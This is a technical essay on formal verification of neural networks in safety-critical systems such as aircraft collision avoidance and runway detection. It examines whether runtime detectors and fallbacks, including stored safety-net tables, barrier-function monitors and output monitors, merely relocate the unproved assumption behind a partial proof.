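# Whether runtime detection of unverified inputs merely relocates the unverified assumption

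## What does a runtime check on verified inputs do?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights that a training process fits to examples, rather than from rules written by hand. Engineers want to use such networks in aircraft, cars and medical devices, where a wrong output can kill people. Testing cannot settle whether a network is fit for these uses, because there are too many possible inputs to try. In formal verification, engineers use a tool to try to prove mathematically that a trained network's output has a given property for every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tried.

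These proofs usually cover only some of the inputs the network could receive in use. Designers therefore add a check that examines each input while the system runs and hands control to something simpler when the proof doesn't cover that input. The regress objection is that this doesn't turn a partial proof into protection for the whole system, though it appears to. On this view, the system is now safe only if the check catches every input it should, and nobody has proved that it does. Judging the objection requires being exact about which inputs the proof covers and which the check lets through.

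### What a certificate covers

Call the network the learned component, and write f for the function it computes. A certificate is a proof that f satisfies a stated property P for every input in a stated set R, the verified region:

for every x in R, P(x, f(x)) holds.

The yearly contest for verification tools poses its problems in this form. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) explains that each problem consists of a network, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. The input condition fixes R and the output condition fixes P. A tool looks for a counterexample, which is an input that meets the input condition but produces an output that breaks the output condition. If the tool shows that no counterexample can exist, the property holds. If time runs out first, it remains unknown whether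 the property holds.

One example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined 45 prototype neural networks for this system. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right.

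Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of these networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. They could not prove within the time limit that one network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, and they found an input that violates another property.

The proof assumes that the input is within the limits of R, so it establishes nothing about the output for an input even slightly outside them. A property proved within such limits can fail outside them. Around one test point, Katz and colleagues proved that the advice stays the same when each input value changes by up to 0.025. When they allowed changes of up to 0.05, they found an input for which the advice differed.

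The other recurring example is a runway detector, a network that takes a camera image from a landing aircraft and draws a box around the runway. Here R is tiny. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) sought certificates around 40 synthetic images of a single airport, Reykjavík, in clear weather. Each image is 256 by 256 pixels in colour, so the network receives nearly 200,000 numbers. A certificate would guarantee that the area shared by the predicted and true boxes stays at least half of the total area they cover, under small shifts in brightness or contrast, or noise of at most 0.002 per pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, that much noise is about half of one step in an ordinary 256-level image.

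So even if every proof had succeeded, R would consist of 40 small neighbourhoods in an enormous space. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) describe most arrays of pixels as meaningless noise, with natural images forming a thin curved surface among them. A ball of small pixel changes around one photograph touches only a little of that surface, and an image of the same scene from another viewpoint can lie outside the ball. Their method instead proves properties over ranges of camera movement, for flat, unobstructed scenes. This extends R to viewpoint changes that matter for a landing aircraft, though each proof still starts from one image.

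### One cycle of operation

The check, called a detector here, accepts each input it classifies as in R and rejects the rest. One cycle of the collision-avoidance system would run as follows.

1. The sensors measure the encounter and supply the five numbers.
2. The detector compares those numbers with R.
3. If it accepts them, the network scores the five advisories and the best one goes out. If it rejects them, the system ignores the network and a fallback takes over.
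4. The aircraft acts on the result, the encounter changes, and the sensors measure again.

When the input is five numbers, the second step can be an exact check, which tests membership in a stored set and has no learned part. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies a collision-avoidance design of this kind, in which a stored table overrides the network wherever the network errs. For camera images, designers often use a learned detector, whose decision rule they fit to data. Such a detector can use more than the input. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) surveys monitors that observe the network's inputs, internal layers or outputs and raise an alert when something looks wrong.

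The fallback is what the system does after the check rejects an input. It may switch to a conventional controller, stop, or hand over to a person. The idea of switching to a fallback is older than its use with neural networks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) traces it to the Simplex principle, under which a high-performance controller stays in control only while monitored conditions hold, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when they fail. Switching reduces performance, and the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the backup as a controller with high assurance and less capability.

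A fallback can also be dangerous in itself. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) takes the case of a drone that lands when its vision becomes unreliable, which is no help if there are trees or a road underneath. The drone's ordinary flight has to keep it within reach of a safe landing place before anything goes wrong. Timing raises a similar difficulty, since a switch may come too late to recover. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) the monitor computes the states that the system could reach shortly, and triggers the fail-safe before the system leaves the certified region. ("Certificate" in that title means a learned function that serves as evidence of safety, which is a different thing from a certificate as defined above.)

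### When the proof carries over to operation

The accepted set A contains the inputs that the detector lets through to the learned component. A may differ from R, and there are four possible cases.

| | Detector accepts (input in A) | Detector rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Input in R** | The certificate guarantees P | False alarm: the fallback acts although the proof covered this input |
| **Input outside R** | Missed departure: the network acts and no proof covers its output | Correct rejection: the fallback acts |

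Suppose a certificate covers intruders at distances from 1,000 to 5,000 feet, and a badly calibrated detector accepts everything from 1,200 to 5,100 feet. The detector raises a false alarm for an intruder at 1,100 feet and misses a departure from the certified range at 5,050 feet. The network may well give good advice at 5,050 feet, but the certificate provides no reason to expect it.

We can conclude that every accepted input gets an output satisfying P only if every accepted input lies in R (A ⊆ R). A detector with this property is complete, and one that accepts even a single input outside R is incomplete. False alarms don't affect completeness, since A can be much smaller than R and still lie inside it, but they reduce availability and make the system rely more on the fallback.

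Verification researchers use the word "complete" differently. In the tool descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues collect, a complete verifier always reaches a yes or no answer if it has enough time. An engineer could use a complete verifier to obtain the certificate and then guard the network with an incomplete detector.

Full completeness is more than the system needs in operation. Let O be the set of inputs that actually occur while the system is in use. The guarantee holds in practice if every input in both A and O lies in R, or A ∩ O ⊆ R. In the invented example, the gap between 5,000 and 5,100 feet does no harm if the sensors never report an intruder at those distances. This weaker condition is easier to satisfy but harder to prove, because it depends on which inputs the environment and the sensors will produce, and no analysis of f can establish that.

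### Four sets that are easy to confuse

Discussions of runtime checks often treat the inputs a network was "designed for", "trained on" or "good at" as the same as the inputs the proof covers. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish the first three of these sets for a vision-based landing system. R, the set of inputs the proof covers, has to be added as a fourth.

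The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. People choose these conditions, and another team could choose different ones. They are usually described in terms of the physical world rather than pixels. For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues require a runway with distinctive markings, fully visible, in clear daylight. The aircraft must be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out and within set limits on its angles. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a later version of the image collection they used, refines the cone and adds an "Extended ODD" band around it.

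The training distribution is the source of the training examples, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those examples. Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution inside the ODD because developers generally collect data to represent the ODD. They add that in theory neither set has to contain the other. Their own data are an example, since only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images fell inside the approach cone. They removed the other 4,344 before training. If they had kept them, an image taken from outside the cone would have been in-distribution but outside the ODD.

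The edge of this set is also vague, which matters to anyone building a detector around it. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened ordinary test photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. No step marks the point where the photographs stop being in-distribution.

Guérin and colleagues use the term "model scope" for the set of inputs that the component handles correctly, meaning all x for which f(x) matches the true answer. This set is specific to one trained network, and retraining would change it. Ideally, a detector would recognise this set, but testing membership directly requires the true answer, and a system that had the true answer would not need the network. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*,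 illustrate the difference between the model scope and the ODD with a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the reader's ODD. A European sign that the network failed to learn because of how its developers set up the training lies inside the ODD but outside the model scope.

R matches none of these. For example, an image of the Reykjavík runway could be taken from inside the approach cone in clear daylight but be slightly blurred, as if by a badly focused lens. The operating conditions are still within the ODD. If the training images were all sharp, the blurred image is OOD. The network may still find the runway. The image is almost certainly outside R, because the certificates cover slight noise and changes of brightness and contrast, and blur is a different kind of change.

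An input in R can also get a wrong answer if P is weaker than correctness. The runway certificates require an overlap of at least 0.5 between the predicted and the true box, whereas Dario and colleagues count a box as correct only if the overlap is at least 0.7. An overlap of 0.6 would satisfy the certificate but count as an error in their experiment. In the collision-avoidance case, a network that never advises "clear of conflict" may still advise a turn in the wrong direction.

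A detector built to recognise one of these sets therefore does not necessarily recognise R. If an OOD detector accepts an image, we can conclude at most that the image resembles the training data. We would need a further argument to show that the image also lies in R, and that argument would usually fail for an R as small as the runway detector's.

### The safety case

In many industries, regulators and customers expect a safety case and do not approve a certificate or a detector on its own. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The use and environment are essential because, as Hodge and colleagues point out, safety claims hold only relative to the operational design domain (ODD). They add that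 developers must maintain the case for as long as the system is in service and record any violations of its requirements.

A safety case for such a system must cover both inputs the detector rejects and inputs it accepts. If the detector rejects an input, safety depends on the fallback. If the detector accepts it, the certificate guarantees P provided that the input lies in R, and the safety case must also include a reason why P is enough to prevent harm. The certificate cannot establish that the input lies in R, because it is a proof about f, not about the detector.

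## How does the regress argument run, and what does it establish?

Designers add a detector so that only inputs in R reach the network. The regress argument is about how anyone knows that the detector does this. Its premises are numbered below.

1. The certificate guarantees P for an input only if that input lies in R.
2. While the system runs, only the detector can establish that an accepted input lies in R.
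3. The detector establishes this for every accepted input only if it is complete, and completeness is a claim about all possible inputs, including those that nobody foresaw.
4. Nobody has proved that the detector is complete.
5. If engineers add a second detector to catch what the first one misses, the guarantee depends on the pair being complete. That is again a claim about inputs nobody foresaw, and nobody has proved it either.

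The last step applies equally to a third detector, a fourth, and so on.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of a certificate, and premise 2 describes the design. Premise 4 is sometimes false. When R is a set of limits on five numbers and the detector only compares the numbers with those limits, someone may be able to prove completeness, and then the argument stops there.

Premise 5 is easy to overstate, because when there are two detectors, neither has to be complete on its own. An input gets past the pair only if both detectors accept it, so if their accepted sets are A₁ and A₂, the guarantee requires only that A₁ ∩ A₂ ⊆ R, meaning that no input outside R is accepted by both. Completeness of the pair is therefore a weaker claim than completeness of either detector, though it is still a claim about every possible input.

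Some safety engineers describe the relocation without meaning it as a criticism. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) treats monitoring as a way to certify a system while it runs, which moves the problem of assurance from development to operation.

### Why the detector may be as hard to assure as the network

The premises don't establish how hard it would be to support the claim about the detector. If that were much easier than assuring the network, the argument would show only that the detector still needs to be assured. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) gives the strongest published reasons to doubt that it is much easier. The paper examines runtime assurance, a design that uses the Simplex principle to guard an untrusted function with monitors and a trusted alternative. The design makes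 sense only if the monitors, the switch and the alternative all deserve more trust than the function they guard.

Fenn and colleagues doubt that this is always achievable when the untrusted function is a neural network. A monitor needs a specification that engineers can implement correctly, but many monitors for out-of-distribution inputs are themselves built with machine learning. A monitor for the operational design domain works only if someone can define the domain completely, which is a problem when the network performs perception. Some inputs that make a network fail resemble its training data, and nobody can specify those in advance. For the most critical functions, current aviation practice would also require the monitor to detect every failure condition correctly under all operating conditions. Fenn and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can meet that requirement for a learned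 function.

They make their strongest claim about systems with several monitors and several alternatives. Choosing among the alternatives means deciding under uncertainty, and the decision logic "may, itself, be a complex (possibly AI/ML-based) function". Assuring the whole scheme is then at least as hard as assuring the network alone.

They also object that a narrower design called value overriding, in which the system replaces an uncertain estimate with a safe worst-case value, can be circular. If the grip between a car's tyres and the road is uncertain, for instance, the system might assume that the road is slippery. Some versions tolerate more uncertainty when the situation appears to be low-risk, so they have to identify the situation first. In general this is the same perception problem again, and the designers need assured perception to assure quantities that themselves come from perception.

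The same reasoning applies to any runtime detector that has to interpret a scene. The operating conditions for the runway detector require a fully visible runway. To check that condition from the camera image, a runtime detector would have to find the runway, which is the task that made a neural network necessary. A check that compares five numbers with stored limits avoids this circularity.

Fenn and colleagues don't think the difficulty is universal. They see better prospects when engineers can specify the decision logic precisely, because even a learned implementation may then be feasible to verify. They also say there is compelling evidence that runtime assurance works well in aviation, but they are concerned about whether this carries over to neural networks.

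Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, reach a similar position from work on self-driving cars. They want a monitor to be verifiable, tolerant (it intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (it keeps the car safe across a wide range of typical conditions), but argue that a conventional monitor can have only two of these properties. Their example is a monitor that detects obstacles using lidar, a laser range sensor, in falling snow. If the monitor treats snowflakes as obstacles, it brakes unnecessarily. A crude filter removes some real obstacles along with the snowflakes, and a filter good enough to tell them apart may be too complex to verify. Their design avoids this trade-off by giving the monitor a different task.

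### Three conclusions of different strength

People draw at least three conclusions from the regress argument, and they need different premises.

The most modest conclusion is that some unproved assumption remains, which follows from premises 1 to 4. Let O again be the set of inputs that actually occur. Without a detector, the guarantee assumes that all of these inputs lie in R (O ⊆ R), and with a detector, it assumes that all the accepted ones lie in R (A ∩ O ⊆ R). If nobody has proved the second claim, a safety case that cites the certificate and the detector still has a gap.

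A stronger conclusion is that the remaining assumption is of the same kind as the one the detector was meant to remove. Premises 1 to 4 don't establish this, because they would also be true of a detector consisting of twenty lines of ordinary code that nobody had verified yet. The conclusion needs a further premise of the sort Fenn and colleagues supply, namely that the detector is itself learned or depends on perception, so that assuring it requires the kind of evidence nobody could produce for the network. Premise 5 extends the problem to further detectors only if they share this weakness. Whether the assumption is of the same kind therefore depends on the detector.

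Even where the new assumption is of the same kind as the original, it is no stronger. If every input that occurs lies in R, then every accepted input that occurs lies in R too, whatever the detector does. The reverse doesn't hold. If the landing aircraft flies into fog and the camera produces images outside R, the original assumption is false, but the new one is still true as long as the detector rejects those images. Using the detector also requires a separate assumption about the fallback, which now has to land the aircraft or abort the landing safely.

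The strongest conclusion, that runtime detection gains nothing, requires the further premise that an incomplete detector is worthless, or at least that it prevents no more harm than it causes. None of the five premises implies this, and neither does the difficulty of assuring perception. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Models are Central to AI Assurance* presents a view on which nobody can assure the accuracy of learned perception at all, and responds by recommending guards and defence in depth.

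Jackson and colleagues come closest to saying that nothing is gained. They hold that a monitor too complex to verify adds no significant confidence, apart from the modest value of a second implementation. But they add that such monitors are still useful, though insufficient to ensure safety. One of their examples is automatic emergency braking, which many cars have even though it may brake too late to prevent a collision.

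Their position distinguishes a detector's effect on safety from what the developer can demonstrate about that effect. A detector can reduce the harm a system does even if nobody can show by how much, but a reduction that nobody can show counts for little in a safety case. "Nothing has been gained" is therefore a poor description of what happens on the road or in the air, though it may sometimes be nearly right about what the developer can demonstrate.

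### Counting the harm

The effect on harm can be written as a short formula. Assume that P is enough to prevent harm whenever the network acts on an input in R. Then

harm per input ≤ q·b·s + r·g

where

- q is the chance that an input lies outside R;
- b is the chance that the detector misses such a departure;
- s is the chance that a missed departure does harm;
- r is the chance that the fallback takes over;
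- g is the chance that a fallback does harm.

The first term covers departures the detector misses, and the second covers everything it rejects, rightly or wrongly. If the five figures are upper limits, the total is too. Without a detector, the harm is q·h, where h is the share of all departures that cause harm when the network acts on them.

With the invented figures q = 0.001, b = 0.05, r = 0.01, g = 0.001 and h = 0.1, 100 out of 100,000 inputs lie outside R, and 10 of those would do harm without a detector. The detector misses 5 of the 100. It also triggers 1,000 fallbacks, one of which does harm.

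| Expected harm per 100,000 inputs | From departures | From fallbacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Detector, a tenth of missed departures harmful (s = 0.1) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Detector, every missed departure harmful (s = 1) | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Without a detector, harm occurs once in 10,000 inputs. With one, the rate falls to 1.5 in 100,000 if the missed departures are typical of departures in general, but only to 6 in 100,000 if the detector misses the dangerous ones. The second case matters because inputs that cause errors in the detector may also cause errors in the network. A detector that catches 95% of departures could then miss half of the harmful ones.

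Nobody has proved this detector complete, and it isn't. It still prevents 40% to 85% of the harm, so the premises of the regress argument can all be true while the claim that nothing has been gained is false.

The gain vanishes when r·g ≥ q(h − b·s), that is, when the fallbacks do at least as much harm as the detector prevents. Any net loss has to come from fallbacks, because the harmful departures that the detector misses would have done harm without it too. This means b·s can't exceed h, and at worst the detector catches no harmful departures. With the figures above, the gain disappears once the fallback takes over on 9.5% of inputs if s = 0.1, or on 5% if s = 1. Of the 1,000 fallbacks in the example, 905 are false alarms.

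All this assumes that q stays the same once the detector is in place. If an operator trusts the detector and starts flying in worse weather, departures become more common. If every missed departure is harmful, a rise from 100 to about 180 departures per 100,000 inputs would cancel the whole gain.

Some measurements of real monitors have a similar structure. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, divide the hazard of an unmonitored system into the part a monitor removes and the part that remains, and measure lost availability separately. In one experiment, they ran 53 driving simulations in which a pedestrian steps out between parked cars while faults degrade the camera image. When they measured hazard by the pedestrian detector's errors, the monitor removed about three quarters of it and reduced availability by 6.5%. When they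 measured hazard by accidents, about 15% of the runs ended in a collision without the monitor. The monitor prevented only half of these collisions and reduced availability by 80%.

Stopping the car did no harm in that simulation, because only collisions with the pedestrian counted against safety. Guerin and colleagues also tested a drone choosing where to make an emergency landing, and there the fallback was dangerous. If the monitor rejected every candidate site, the drone cut its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. They compared the landing sites chosen with and without the monitor and found that it removed about a third of the hazard overall. In some cases the monitor made the landing more dangerous by rejecting good sites.

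The runway experiment of Dario and colleagues shows that adding another incomplete detector can still catch errors, though it also led to more images being rejected when the network was right. The network gave a wrong output on 20.2% of the ordinary test images. A monitor of operating conditions reduced the share of images with accepted errors to 15.6%. Adding a monitor of image properties reduced it to 12.7%, and adding a third monitor, which examined the network's internal values, reduced it to 10.5%. The share of images rejected although the network was right rose from 15.9% with the first monitor to 27.5% with two and 31.1% with all three. The experiment counted wrong outputs, not departures from a verified region, so these figures are not direct evidence about b.

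Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the numbers. If a second detector like the one in the invented example made its mistakes independently of the first, total harm would be about 2 in 100,000, which is much better than 6 but slightly worse than 1.5. Someone would also have to support the claim that the mistakes are independent.

In practice, developers often can't fill in the formula. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that runtime monitors typically report whether a constraint is violated but don't quantify confidence in failure probabilities. A developer who has only such reports doesn't know b and needs separate tests to estimate it.

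### When is a regress vicious?

Philosophers call a regress vicious if it gives a reason to reject the theory that produces it, and benign if it doesn't. An endless series can be benign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* points out that every natural number has a successor, and that few people have found this worrying.

The entry illustrates a vicious regress with borrowed sugar. Anne borrows a bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. Everyone can say where the bag came from, but nobody ever supplied any sugar. A guarantee is like the sugar if each detector can pass it on only when another detector guarantees that the first one works.

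Whether such a chain is vicious depends partly on what it was supposed to explain. The philosopher Ricki Bliss, whose work the entry discusses, argues that an endless chain can explain each member by the next without explaining why anything in the chain has the property at all. Similarly, a second detector may explain why a foggy image that the first one missed didn't reach the network, but not why the system as a whole deserves a guarantee.

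Bob Hale draws a further distinction between transmissive and non-transmissive explanations. An explanation of why one item has a property is transmissive if the next item must have that property in order to confer it. Peter Klein uses the idea to defend endless chains of reasons for a belief. In his view, one proposition can be a reason for another simply by making it more probable. Both may need to be justified, but the second doesn't inherit its justification from the first.

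We can be certain that P holds for every accepted input only if we are certain that every accepted input lies in R, so a chain of detectors with no proof anywhere never yields a guarantee. But a detector that catches 95% of departures from R can reduce harm even if nobody has proved that it catches them. The regress is therefore vicious for a developer who promised a proof covering the whole system, but not necessarily for one who promised a lower rate of harm.

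The second developer still needs evidence for the 95%, and that evidence also rests on assumptions. *The Regress Problem* describes three patterns from ancient scepticism. A chain of reasons goes on for ever (infinite regress), stops at something merely assumed (hypothesis), or returns to its starting point (circularity). No engineer builds infinitely many detectors, so the practical dangers are hypothesis and circularity. A chain may end with a detector that everyone trusts for no stated reason, or it may be circular, as when assured perception is needed to assure perception. A chain can end harmlessly if the last claim has a different kind of support, such as a proof about a simple piece of code or a measured error rate from a suitable test.

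One way to reach such an end is to replace the claim that the detector never misses with a claim about probabilities. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, start from the same difficulty as the regress argument, since a guarantee is void when the system leaves the conditions under which it was verified. Their monitors estimate the probability that each verification assumption holds, and a further function combines the estimates into one confidence that the guarantee applies. If M is a monitor's output and H is the event that its assumption holds, the error they most want to limit is

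max over p of [p − Pr(H | M = p)].

This error is the largest amount by which a monitor's stated confidence exceeds how often the assumption actually holds. If a monitor reports 90% confidence and the assumption holds in only 80% of such cases, the error is at least 0.1. If the error is zero or less, the monitor never overstates its confidence.

Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on the error of the combined confidence, and they tested the method on simulated control problems involving a car on a hill and an underwater vehicle. Linking that confidence to actual safety also requires that the verified model account for most of the real system's safe behaviour, and that violations of the assumptions be likely to lead to failure. No proof about the network can establish these claims about the world, but they allow for a margin of error, so a small shortfall loosens the bound, whereas a single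 missed departure would have broken the original guarantee. The probabilities also depend on a particular distribution of starting states, system dynamics and sensor behaviour, so the developer has to justify expecting that distribution in service.

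## When can the check itself be proved complete?

Premise 4 of the regress argument, that nobody has proved the detector complete, is false for some published designs. The clearest case is the safety net, a collision-avoidance design in which a stored table overrides the network wherever the network errs, which makes the detector an exact check. Two other designs reach a proof differently: one verifies the region just ahead of the system at every time step, and the other monitors the network's outputs and ignores its inputs. Each proof depends on further claims, so the regress objection becomes a question of what those claims are and how well they can be supported.

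### A list of the places where the network fails

ACAS Xu began as a set of lookup tables. The tables need at least 4 GiB of memory, while Christensen and colleagues note that the latest versions of one current flight management computer have 512 MB. A neural network trained to imitate the tables needs far less memory but makes mistakes, which the safety net corrects.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, built the first one in four steps.

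1. They cut the input space into boxes whose edges are the table's own grid values. A box might cover distances from 2,000 to 2,500 feet, together with a range for each of two angles.
2. For each box B, they used verification tools to test whether N(B) ⊆ T(B). Here N(B) is the set of advisories that the network can give anywhere in the box, and T(B) is the set that the table gives there.
3. If the tools could not confirm this, they stored the box with its table entries.
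4. In flight, the check looks in the store first. If the current input falls in a stored box, the system returns the table's advisory, and otherwise it asks the network.

To prove completeness, let D be the region that the boxes cover together, and let R be the union of the boxes that passed. Every input in D lies in some box, and every box either passed or went into the store. If the check does not find an input in D in the store, that input must lie in a box that passed, so it lies in R. The proof does not require predicting which encounters will occur, because the boxes leave no gaps.

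The design also errs on the safe side. A box that the tools could not decide goes into the store, so an inconclusive result only uses more memory. Rejecting an input is harmless too, because the system then falls back to the table, which is the behaviour the designers originally wanted.

The argument requires the input to lie in D. The store lists only failures, so it does not include inputs outside D. Without a separate range check, the system would pass such an input to the network.

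Damour and colleagues carried this out on a reduced problem. They fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and considered only encounters with no vertical separation left, which left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. A fast tool that computes outer limits on the network's outputs took about 15 minutes, and two slower solvers then spent two to three days on the boxes it left undecided. The two networks they selected agreed with the table on 95.4% and 95.8% of its entries. The networks occupied 122 MB and 218 MB, and their stores only 162 kB and 39 kB.

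Agreement of 95% would be a poor guarantee without the store. At ranges beyond 10,000 feet, 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict", so a network can score well by getting the easy encounters right. Within 5,000 feet only 15% are, and the networks were less accurate at short range.

The proof also guarantees somewhat less than full agreement with the table. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives a single advisory, and a network that passes must give the same one. In the rest, the table's advisory changes within the box. If the advisory is strong left at one corner and strong right at another, the network passes with either answer anywhere in the box.

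### What happens between grid points

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems that give horizontal and vertical advice. They ran each network on every point of the table's grid and stored the points where it was wrong, without using boxes or verification tools.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
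| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of all networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

By these figures, the HCAS store holds about 7,500 points and the VCAS store about 800,000. A better network needs a smaller store, but the system would be correct even with a very bad network, because the store would correct all of its errors. On an ordinary workstation processor, both systems answered in less than 50 millionths of a second, and ACAS X needs one answer per second.

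Christensen and colleagues describe the result as 100% correct across the "discretized" operating domain. The qualification matters because, if the table advises weak left at 2,000 feet and again at 2,500 feet, a network could match it at both points and still answer "clear of conflict" at 2,200 feet. Testing the grid points would miss this, but verifying the whole box would reveal it, and the box would go into the store.

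The HCAS and VCAS designs avoid the problem by rounding each measured encounter to the nearest grid point before consulting the store or the network, so the network never receives an off-grid value such as 2,200 feet. R is then the finite set of grid points. Almost no real encounter lies exactly in R, but rounding puts every input there, so the check is complete for what the network receives.

An advisory that suits a grid point has not been proved to suit the encounters that round to it. HCAS has 41 values for each angle. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9° apart, and rounding can shift an intruder's bearing by up to 4.5°. At a distance of 10,000 feet, that is a sideways displacement of nearly 800 feet. The original table-based systems interpolate between grid points, so they might give different advice for the same encounter. Christensen and colleagues call their rounding a deliberate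 deviation and leave a guarantee over continuous ranges to future work.

The box method covers every real-valued input in its boxes but sometimes allows more than one answer, while the grid method fixes the answer exactly but only for grid points. Neither has been scaled to the real system. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second and stops at a range of 56,000 feet, while the standards cover speeds from 0 to 600 knots and require surveillance out to about 85,000 feet. An aircraft 80,000 feet away would be treated as if it were 56,000 feet away unless something else excluded it.

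### Verifying only what lies ahead

A safety net does all its proving before the flight. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, do much of theirs during it. The learned evidence of safety that they verify is a barrier function, which assigns a number B(x) to every state x of a system. It has to meet three conditions:

- B(x) is at least zero in every starting state;
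- B(x) is negative in every unsafe state;
- wherever B(x) is at least zero, dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

For the system to become unsafe, B would have to fall from zero to below zero. The third condition rules this out because it doesn't allow B's rate of change to be negative when B is zero.

When B is a neural network, someone has to verify these conditions, and verifying them for all states quickly becomes infeasible as the number of dimensions grows. If a grid needs 100 points along each dimension, a six-dimensional space needs a trillion points, but a single path through it needs only about 100. The whole path is not known in advance, but the next few seconds of it are fairly predictable.

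The monitor therefore works in short steps, each time predicting the region the system could soon reach and verifying the conditions only there. If observations arrive every ε seconds and the fallback needs h seconds' warning, the monitor has to look 2ε + h seconds ahead. One ε passes while it computes, and its verdict must then hold for another ε until the next verdict arrives.

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu prove that a positive verdict guarantees that the conditions will hold for the next h seconds if the predicted region contains everything the system can do, the verifier is correct, and each computation finishes within ε. The controller can be a black box as long as the limits on its commands are known. The method uses no stored R, because the monitor in effect produces a new, small one at each step.

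They tested this on a simulated satellite approaching another, with a state of six numbers and a step of 0.1 seconds. Verifying one barrier network in advance had given no result after two hours. The monitor looked up to 20 seconds ahead and took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average. That average is well within the 0.1-second step, but the theorem requires every step to finish in time. The computation is heaviest near the edge of the safe region, where a late answer would do the most damage.

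One of the barrier networks was invalid, and advance verification found a counterexample in six seconds. With a 4-second lookahead, the monitor warned on only 5 of 323 simulated approaches, and with a 20-second lookahead it warned on 181. On the other 142, the barrier conditions held throughout the approach, even though they don't hold across the whole state space.

### Monitoring the outputs instead of the images

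For a camera-based system, a set of verified images is hard to describe, let alone check. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead ask which sequences of network outputs would keep the system safe, regardless of which images produced them.

The example is TaxiNet, a network that uses images of a taxiway to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle relative to that line. A controller steers the aircraft using those estimates. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never turn more than 35° from it.

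They modelled the controller and the aircraft's motion as a finite-state machine and let the network's estimates take any value. An algorithm then worked backwards from the unsafe states to find every sequence of estimates that could lead to one. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption, which is the least restrictive condition on the network that guarantees safety in the model. At run time, a monitor checks that the network's outputs follow one of these sequences.

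The coarsest version of the model has three positions (left, centre, right) and three headings, so there are nine possible estimates. The aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead. If the network's estimate makes the controller turn right, the aircraft in the model is then on the right and heading right, and another wrong command would take it off the taxiway. Only the three estimates that lead to a left turn are acceptable next, and the other six trigger the monitor. One of the three wrongly places the aircraft in the centre, but this is harmless because the controller still turns left.

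With three positions, the monitor has 7 states, compared with the model's 99. With 101 positions, it has 301 states, compared with the model's 92,709, and took about 80 seconds to compute. The check is exact and doesn't require a certificate for the network, because the monitor compares a short list of possible outputs with a stored machine.

The monitor does need an accurate model of the aircraft. It cannot observe the true position, because measuring that is the network's job. In the model, the aircraft starts from a known place and each command moves it in a fixed way, so the monitor can in effect work out the position from the commands alone. If a gust pushed a real aircraft sideways, the network's estimates might not reveal it, and the monitor could keep accepting outputs that were safe only for the position in the model.

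The monitor also makes the system less available. Păsăreanu and colleagues used 11,108 images to estimate how often the network misclassifies one position as another. In the figures they encoded, it classified an aircraft on the left as being in the centre 68% of the time. As the run gets longer, the probability that the monitor stops the system approaches 1, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

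### Where the assumptions went

| Method | What is proved | What the proof takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Safety net with boxes | For every input in the boxes, the advice is among the table's answers for that box | The table gives safe advice, the fixed speeds are representative, and the sensor values are right |
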